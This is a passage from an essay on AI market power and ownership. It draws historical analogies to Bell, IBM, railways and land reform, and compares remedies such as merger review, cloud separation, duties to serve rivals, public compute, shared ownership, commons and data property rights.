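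The Bell case provides the best evidence of the six, because it has a comparison group and Bell's market position did not change at the same time. But citations measure inventions better than products, and patent examiners add some of the citations. Bell was also a regulated monopoly with a fairly secure income, which probably explains why it cut its own research only a little. A lab that has to win customers every month might cut back much more.

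The Bell case suggests that open weights will help competition most where the owners of chips and customer networks do not sell a competing product. A start-up that adapts K3 to inspect welds can reach factories directly, but one that builds a writing assistant has to compete with companies that already supply most offices with word processors.

### From mainframes to personal computers

The day after Bell settled, IBM settled an antitrust case of its own by agreeing to sell its machines as well as rent them out. Few customers could afford to buy or rent one. In 1964 IBM announced a new family of mainframes, the large computers that companies and governments shared among many users, at rents of $2,700 to $115,000 a month. IBM had roughly 70% of the market.

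The Apple II cost $1,298 in 1977, less than half a month's rent for the cheapest of those mainframes. By 2000 half of American households had a computer, up from 8% in 1984, according to the Census Bureau. Ownership spread without any government confiscating machines. Chips became cheap enough that people who had never had a computer could buy one, and manufacturers competed to supply them. Of the six cases, this one is closest to what Hayek hoped competition would do.

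Cheap hardware gave millions of people their own computers, but control shifted to Microsoft, whose software most of them used. IBM built its personal computer, launched in 1981, from parts that other companies could buy, and used an operating system from Microsoft. Dozens of manufacturers copied the machine, but nearly all of them needed Microsoft's software and a processor designed by Intel or compatible with Intel's. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly.

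Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, compares the early years of personal computing with the present in his essay *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, July 2026). In the 1970s, Californian "hardware hackers" who distrusted IBM believed that small, cheap machines could make computing a tool of liberation, and the personal computer grew out of their movement. Barak thinks AI is going the other way. Scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance regularly varies with the resources put into it, favour ever larger data centres. He worries that the few who can afford the largest systems could capture all the value they produce. He does not think this is inevitable, because people and legislators can choose to give up some efficiency to keep control spread out.

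His comparison holds for the most capable models and fails for older capabilities. Small open models now run on a laptop, much as a small business in 1980 could use a desktop computer for work that had once required a mainframe. Whether owning a small model protects people depends on how much they lose by using it instead of a larger one. Mainframes and supercomputers kept getting faster after 1980, but an accountant with a spreadsheet did not need one to keep her clients. If a law firm with the newest model consistently won cases against firms with last year's, owning last year's model would give little protection. In his essay, Barak argues from history and gives no data on the size of this loss, which probably varies by occupation.

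### Where the analogies break

Land cannot be copied, so when Japan gave a field to a tenant, the landlord lost it, and redistribution put the two in direct conflict. A developer that publishes its model weights keeps a copy and loses only the power to exclude others and the income from doing so.

Chips are more like land, but they don't last as long. A Japanese farmer who received a field in 1948 could leave it to his grandchildren. If the world's stock of compute kept tripling every year, as Epoch AI assumed in its illustrative scenario, today's chips would make up a ninth of the total after two years. A government that shared out chips once would soon have to do it again to keep ownership of compute widely spread.

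AI customers have more alternatives than most rail shippers had, at least where several suppliers offer models of similar quality, so they have less need for common-carrier rules. A farmer in Iowa with one rail line nearby had to use it or haul his wheat for miles, while a company can download an open model in hours or send its questions to a data centre on another continent.

Rails have the advantage of lasting longer than chips. Tracks from the 1880s were still carrying freight in the 1920s, whoever owned them. Kshirsagar estimates that AI chips are useful for one to three years, so he thinks a bust would leave little for newcomers to buy cheaply. That is probably too pessimistic, since rents for AI chips rose by about 30% in 2026, which would be odd if older chips were nearly worthless. He suggests that open weights might be the asset that survives a crash, but they too go out of date.

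A patent granted in Bell's time expired after 17 years and required the inventor to publish the invention, which anybody could read from the day the patent appeared. The decree therefore only gave companies permission to use inventions that Bell had already described. A closed model's weights are a trade secret, which has no expiry date and never has to be disclosed. A court that wanted to treat weights like Bell's patents would also have to make the company hand over the file.

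The order would also have to cover future models, because existing ones would be out of date within a year or two. A developer that expected to give away each new model would have less reason to spend billions of dollars training it.

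## Ownership arrangements meant to spread power

A court could force an AI developer to share its weights, as the Bell decree forced AT&T to license its patents. Most other proposals for spreading power let the developer keep its weights and change something else, such as which companies it may buy, who gets chip time, who receives the profits or who owns the data. Each would strengthen some of the six premises. Nearly all also give new power to someone, such as a regulator or a fund manager, so it matters who that is and whether anyone can overrule them.

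### Blocking mergers and partnerships

Competition authorities have the most influence before two companies combine. In 2020 Nvidia agreed to pay $40 billion for Arm, a British company that licenses its processor designs to much of the chip industry, including Nvidia's rivals. The FTC sued in December 2021 to block the deal, and Nvidia abandoned it two months later. Amazon and Google both build server processors on Arm's designs, so the deal would have made them depend on Nvidia for those designs as well as for many of their AI chips.

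Undoing a merger years later is much harder. In 2020 the FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC lost in November 2025, when a judge found that Meta did not have a monopoly, partly because it now competed with TikTok and YouTube.

Partnerships are easier for regulators to miss because nobody buys the company. But Britain's competition authority examined Microsoft's hiring of most of Inflection's staff. It decided in 2024 that hiring a team this way could count as a merger, but cleared the deal because Inflection had been a weak competitor.

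Blocking deals between companies keeps more owners independent of one another, but it also gives officials more power over them. In July 2025 the US communications regulator approved Skydance's purchase of Paramount, which owns the CBS television network, after Skydance promised to appoint someone to review complaints of bias. An AI company that needed approval for a merger could face similar demands.

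Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that some AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they could slow AI development jointly. A joint slowdown might make AI safer, but a broad exemption could also protect agreements about prices or customers, which the third premise requires owners to decide separately.

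### Separating clouds from AI labs

A law could forbid companies that rent out compute from also selling frontier models, so Google, Microsoft and Amazon would each have to choose one business. A cloud company without its own model would gain nothing by giving a lab slower chips or later deliveries, so labs could rent from it more safely. In December 2025 Tom Wheeler warned that three companies controlled two thirds of AI compute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). Epoch AI estimates that the three largest owners hold 55%.

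Separation would not change who owns the chips, since the cloud businesses would keep them. It might also leave fewer labs, because Google's lab might fail as an independent company when it would have survived as a division. Google pays for much of its AI research out of its other profits. An independent lab would have to raise that money from investors and sign long compute contracts like Anthropic's.

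American courts have so far refused to break up large technology companies. The government has failed in all three attempts, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. One was the Meta case. In another, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had an illegal monopoly in search but declined in September 2025 to make it sell its Chrome browser. In the third, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled on 2 September 2026 that Google must change its advertising system but may keep it, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). She thought a sale was "neither realistic nor needed", as quoted in TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. The Amazon and Apple cases have not yet gone to trial.

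None of the three cases was about cloud computing or AI models. To separate the two, the government would have to win a new case and then persuade a judge to order a sale, or Congress would have to pass a law.

### Duties to serve rivals

A duty to serve lets owners keep their asset but takes away their right to refuse certain customers, much as common-carrier rules did with the railways. The European Union is trying this with AI. On 15 October 2025, Meta barred rival AI assistants from the interface that connects businesses to WhatsApp, leaving Meta AI as the only assistant there. In March 2026 it let rivals back in for a fee, which EU competition officials considered as bad as the ban.

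On 9 June the European Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI chatbots' free access to WhatsApp within five working days and maintain it until the case ends (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). It can fine Meta up to 10% of its annual turnover for disobeying. Teresa Ribera, the EU's antitrust chief, said the Commission acted early because "competition can be lost long before a final decision is adopted". Meta said it would appeal. It complained that some of the world's largest companies could now use a paid product for free, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. That is a fair point about OpenAI, but a start-up with no messaging app needs the access more.

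On 8 December 2026 the EU also designated Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, its law on large platforms, and gave them six months to comply (Hürriyet Daily News, *EU tightens competition rules for Amazon, Microsoft cloud services*). Gatekeepers have to make their services work with competitors' products, and the law limits how far they may favour their own. Neither service met the law's numerical thresholds, so in its preliminary position in June the European Commission had relied instead on high switching costs and on AI tools, which it thought had become decisive when customers choose a cloud (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026).

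Amazon will appeal. Microsoft complained that the Commission had ignored Google, which is third in cloud services but owns more AI compute than anyone. It is also unclear how well a law written mainly for consumer platforms fits the cloud. A separate investigation into that question is still open, according to Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers*. The News International's *EU plans further AI, cloud services scrutiny under DMA* (2026) reports that Ribera has suggested extending the rules so that customers can use several clouds at once.

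The American search case shows how slowly such duties can take effect. Judge Mehta ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors, and his remedies came into force on 3 February 2026. By late May Google had shared none of it, because the committee in charge had not yet decided who counted as a competitor or how to protect users' privacy (MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026)). Both sides have appealed and jointly asked the D.C. Circuit to hear the case as soon as 9 December (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

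Part of the appeal concerns AI, since Mehta's order also limits Google's contracts for its AI apps. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *United States v. Google LLC* (2026) that the trial court never ruled on generative AI markets and should not have created duties to deal with competitors there. The American Economic Liberties Project wants the court to go further, arguing in *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* that Google is using its search profits to dominate generative AI, for example by paying Samsung to make Gemini the default assistant on its phones.

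Ramzanali and Wheeler would extend the duty to the labs themselves. Developers of leading models often sell applications that compete with their customers' products. Under the proposal, developers could not hold back these customers by charging unfairly high prices or providing slower or worse service.

Equal terms are hard to define when chips are scarce. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 free chips, its own lab wants 70,000 and rival labs want 60,000. Charging everyone the same price doesn't settle who gets them. Dividing them in proportion to demand would give the company's lab about 54,000 and the others 46,000, but labs could then exaggerate their demand, and the company would have less reason to build the next data centre. A regulator would have to set the rule and check that the company follows it, and would then hold the cloud company's current power to decide which labs can grow.

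### Public compute

Governments can also own chips and lend them out. The US National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in January 2024, gives researchers computing time, data and software. The task force that designed it asked for $2.6 billion over six years. Anthropic spent about that much on compute and infrastructure every 24 days in the third quarter of 2026. The pilot also relies on private donors, including Nvidia, which pledged $30 million in support, and Microsoft, which pledged $20 million in cloud credits.

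Europe has more hardware of its own. The EU and its member states jointly buy supercomputers through a body called EuroHPC. The fastest, JUPITER in Germany, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. That was about 0.1% of the world's AI compute, and Google owned about 200 times as much.

The EU has larger plans. In 2025 it proposed up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If each chip were as fast as two and a half H100s, the five would have 1.25 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of what Google owned at the end of 2025. The world's stock of AI computing power has been more than doubling each year, so the gigafactories will probably have a much smaller share of it when they open than they would have had at the end of 2025. Private investors are supposed to pay for much of the construction, so they will presumably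 expect much of the capacity.

Public compute can still help people whom the market leaves out. A doctoral student with no money can't buy chip time, however many cloud companies compete to sell it, but a public programme can give her some because her project is good. She will rarely get enough to train a frontier model, but she can test one or adapt an open one.

Researchers who use a public computing programme depend on a state committee for access. In April 2025 the Trump administration froze $2.2 billion in research grants to Harvard after the university rejected its demands. A judge ruled the freeze unlawful that September, but laboratories had gone months without money. A government could cut off computing time in the same way. Having several programmes under different governments would reduce this risk, and having universities own their computers would reduce it further.

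### Shares in the companies

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that people everywhere should be able to invest in the companies that develop AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. Ordinary companies would build it, governments would define the companies' responsibilities, and the companies would strengthen their own governance. Bostrom compares this model with a secret national programme like the Manhattan Project, an international laboratory like CERN, and a treaty organisation like Intelsat, which once ran the world's communications satellites. He thinks open investment would include more of the world than a national project, and would be more practical than a new international body if AGI comes soon.

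The industry is partly moving toward open investment, since Anthropic filed in 2026 to list its shares. Foreign shareholders would share in a company's gains and give its home government some reason to respect its independence, but they would not gain much control. A British investor with Anthropic shares in June 2026 would still have lost access to Claude Fable 5 when the Commerce Department issued its order. People also buy shares in proportion to their money, so open investment on its own would leave out most of the world's poor.

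National funds could buy shares on everyone's behalf. Norway's oil fund is worth about $2 trillion, or roughly $350,000 for every Norwegian, and owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. The government aims to spend around 3% of the fund a year, or about $10,000 a person.

A fund of this size still has little say over any one company. In November 2025 it voted against a Tesla pay package for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion, but shareholders approved it with more than 75% of the vote. Founders' shares with extra votes can keep a fund in the minority permanently. If a national fund bought every Meta share that Mark Zuckerberg doesn't own, it would receive about seven eighths of the dividends, but Zuckerberg could still outvote it every time.

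Giving each citizen her own shares would not solve this either. Few small shareholders vote, and many hold their shares through funds whose managers vote for them. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst (2019) estimated that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which invest the savings of millions of people, cast about a quarter of the votes at large American companies.

The British economist James Meade clearly distinguished income from control. In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), he feared that automation would make output per worker very high while nearly all of it went to a few owners. He wanted a "property-owning democracy", a phrase the Scottish politician Noel Skelton coined in 1923, in which most people would own substantial property. One of his tools was an inheritance tax that rose with the amount each heir received, so that rich people could reduce the tax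 by dividing their money among many heirs.

Meade later proposed that the state should own about half of the country's capital, let private managers run it, and distribute the income to citizens as a social dividend. He called this "topsy-turvy" nationalisation because the state would get income from industry without controlling it. Britain's postwar nationalisations had done the reverse, giving the state control but little income, since it had to pay interest on the bonds it gave the former owners.

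The philosopher John Rawls took up Meade's idea for a different reason. In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), he objected that a welfare state can relieve poverty and still let a small class own nearly all productive assets, and so dominate politics. A property-owning democracy would spread capital and education at the start of people's lives, whereas a welfare state mostly tops up incomes afterwards. This is close to Harrington's argument for spreading land, but a citizen with an index fund has almost no say over how its assets are used, unlike a farmer who decides what to plant in a field. Meade's dividend would help the bookkeeper who has lost her wage pay for a house and an AI service, but she would also need a vote that counted to meet Rawls's objection.

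### Collective ownership and commons

Furendal (2024), a political theorist in Stockholm, asks in *Collective ownership of AI* when the public should own all or part of AI companies. He considers publicly funded research, worker cooperatives, employee shares, citizens' funds that receive shares from companies, public seats on company boards and full nationalisation. His argument from justice starts with training data. He argues that humanity built up its writing and images together, so developers who train on them are enclosing a commons and owe something for it, as Thomas Paine thought landowners did in the 1790s.

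A sceptic can reply that data is non-rival, meaning that one developer's use of it leaves it available to others. Furendal compares the developer to someone who builds a power station on a stream and leaves the water flowing for the next builder. He answers the objection by arguing that the first companies had a chance that will not return, because the web is filling with AI-generated text and models trained on such text may get worse. That worry was reasonable in 2024 but is weaker now that developers deliberately produce trillions of tokens of synthetic text to train on, though latecomers do find more of the web closed to them.

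He admits that the argument from justice supports compensation more than a change of owner, since a tax or a basic income could repay the public. He thinks the case for collective ownership is strongest when AI companies become powerful enough to undermine the laws meant to restrain them. He argues that redistributing their profits wouldn't solve that problem, so elected representatives need to take part in the companies' decisions.

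The liberal objection follows Hayek's warning about a single owner. If the state owns the leading lab, a citizen it mistreats cannot rely on the lab to help her. Furendal acknowledges that a small elite could abuse collective ownership in an undemocratic state. His argument also has a gap, because a company strong enough to defeat the regulators could probably also win over the few officials on its board. Public directors would still bring the more modest benefit of learning about plans that regulators hear of late.

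Ownership by many separate groups would avoid some of this danger. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that shared irrigation canals, forests and fisheries. Many of these communities had managed them for centuries without a private owner or a government in charge. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies her findings to AI. It divides AI into five layers (data, compute, models, knowledge and energy) and assesses how closely each shared project follows the eight principles Ostrom found in long-lasting commons. For example, members are clearly defined, most people affected by the rules can help change them, and penalties for breaking them start small.

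Garrido-Merchán argues that weights and data need such rules even though copying doesn't use them up, because the work of hosting the files, checking the data and defending the licence is rival. People who only download leave that work to others.

Garrido-Merchán's examples include BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers who trained an open model called BLOOM on a French public supercomputer in 2022. They used 384 chips for less than four months. BigScience shows that a large group can make a model without a company owning it, but not that such a group can keep up with the leading labs, which now use over a million H100-equivalents each. He lists this compute bottleneck among the main limits on the idea.

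He also counts the American and European public compute programmes as commons. They fit Ostrom's account poorly, because governments set the rules and researchers apply for computing time. Data cooperatives, which manage their members' data in roughly the way a credit union manages savings, fit it better.

Liberals have little reason to object to commons of this kind, because members can leave and many separate groups hold the assets. But commons need a state that leaves them alone, which English villages did not have during the enclosures.

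### Title to personal data

Some liberals would create more private property. Wernick's *Coase, Property Rights, and the AI Debate Everyone Is Having Backwards* starts from "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960), in which the economist Ronald Coase argued that people can bargain over a harm only once the law has settled who has which rights. If bargaining costs nothing, the right ends up with whoever values it most, no matter who had it first, although the first holder is the one who gets paid. Wernick thinks the AI industry pays nothing for personal data because people have no legal title to their own data. With title, a person could sell her data at a price she accepted and sue a company that took it without asking.

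Coase's reasoning depends on the cost of bargaining, which is a serious problem when there are millions of sellers. Suppose a developer wants the messages of 100 million people. Each person's messages are worth $1 to the developer, but reading and agreeing to a contract takes $5 worth of her time. Nobody will sell, even though each person owns her messages. If an intermediary negotiated one contract for all of them at a cost of ten cents per person, each could gain up to 90 cents.

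Wernick relies on such intermediaries, pointing to the societies that license songs for musicians and to class actions. They could make bargaining easier, but one person's data would still be worth little. Furendal cites research finding that most people who sell their data through existing services earn between $5 and $15 a month. Other people's sales can lower the price further. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues showed in *Too Much Data* (2022) that if my neighbour's data reveals a lot about me, a company that has bought hers has less reason to pay for mine, and I lose privacy whether I sell or not.

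The intermediaries would also become powerful. The two largest American music societies, ASCAP and BMI, have operated under antitrust decrees since 1941 because a radio station could hardly operate without their songs. A society that sold the data of 100 million people would need similar supervision, and its members would need to be free to leave.

Wernick would also protect people from the state by repealing the "third-party doctrine", under which Americans lose most constitutional protection for records they hand to a company. Those records could include their conversations with a chatbot. Police would then need a warrant to get them, though agencies could still buy data that someone had lawfully sold, unless the buyer's contract forbade resale. Wernick quotes Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, in support of giving people control of their data, but Berners-Lee thinks people should not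 be able to sell it.

### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Premises it strengthens | Premises it weakens | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking mergers and partnerships | Many holders, acting independently | Independence from the state | Competition authorities |
| Separating clouds from labs | Holders act independently | Many holders, if separated labs fail | Judges or legislators |
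| Duties to serve rivals | Exit; competition | Title gives control; independence from the state | The regulator who sets the terms |
| Public compute | Exit, for researchers and small firms | Independence from the state | Committees that grant chip time |
| Open global investment | Independence from the state | Title gives control, for small shareholders | Managers and large investors |
| National funds | Exit, by giving people income | Independence from the state, if officials use the votes | Fund managers and ministers |
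| Property-owning democracy | Many holders; exit | Title gives control, if others cast the votes | Managers of pooled shares |
| State-owned AI companies | None reliably | Many holders; independence from the state | The government |
| Commons | Many holders; exit | Competition, if members can't pay for enough compute | Members and their organisers |
| Title to personal data | Title gives control; exit | Many holders, if only large labs can afford the data | Collecting societies |

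Some of these arrangements would work against each other. A government that pays its citizens from shares in Google and Microsoft loses income when its competition authority forces the two to cut their prices. Norway faced a similar conflict in November 2025, when its parliament suspended the oil fund's process for dropping companies on ethical grounds after the finance minister warned that the fund might otherwise have to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies.
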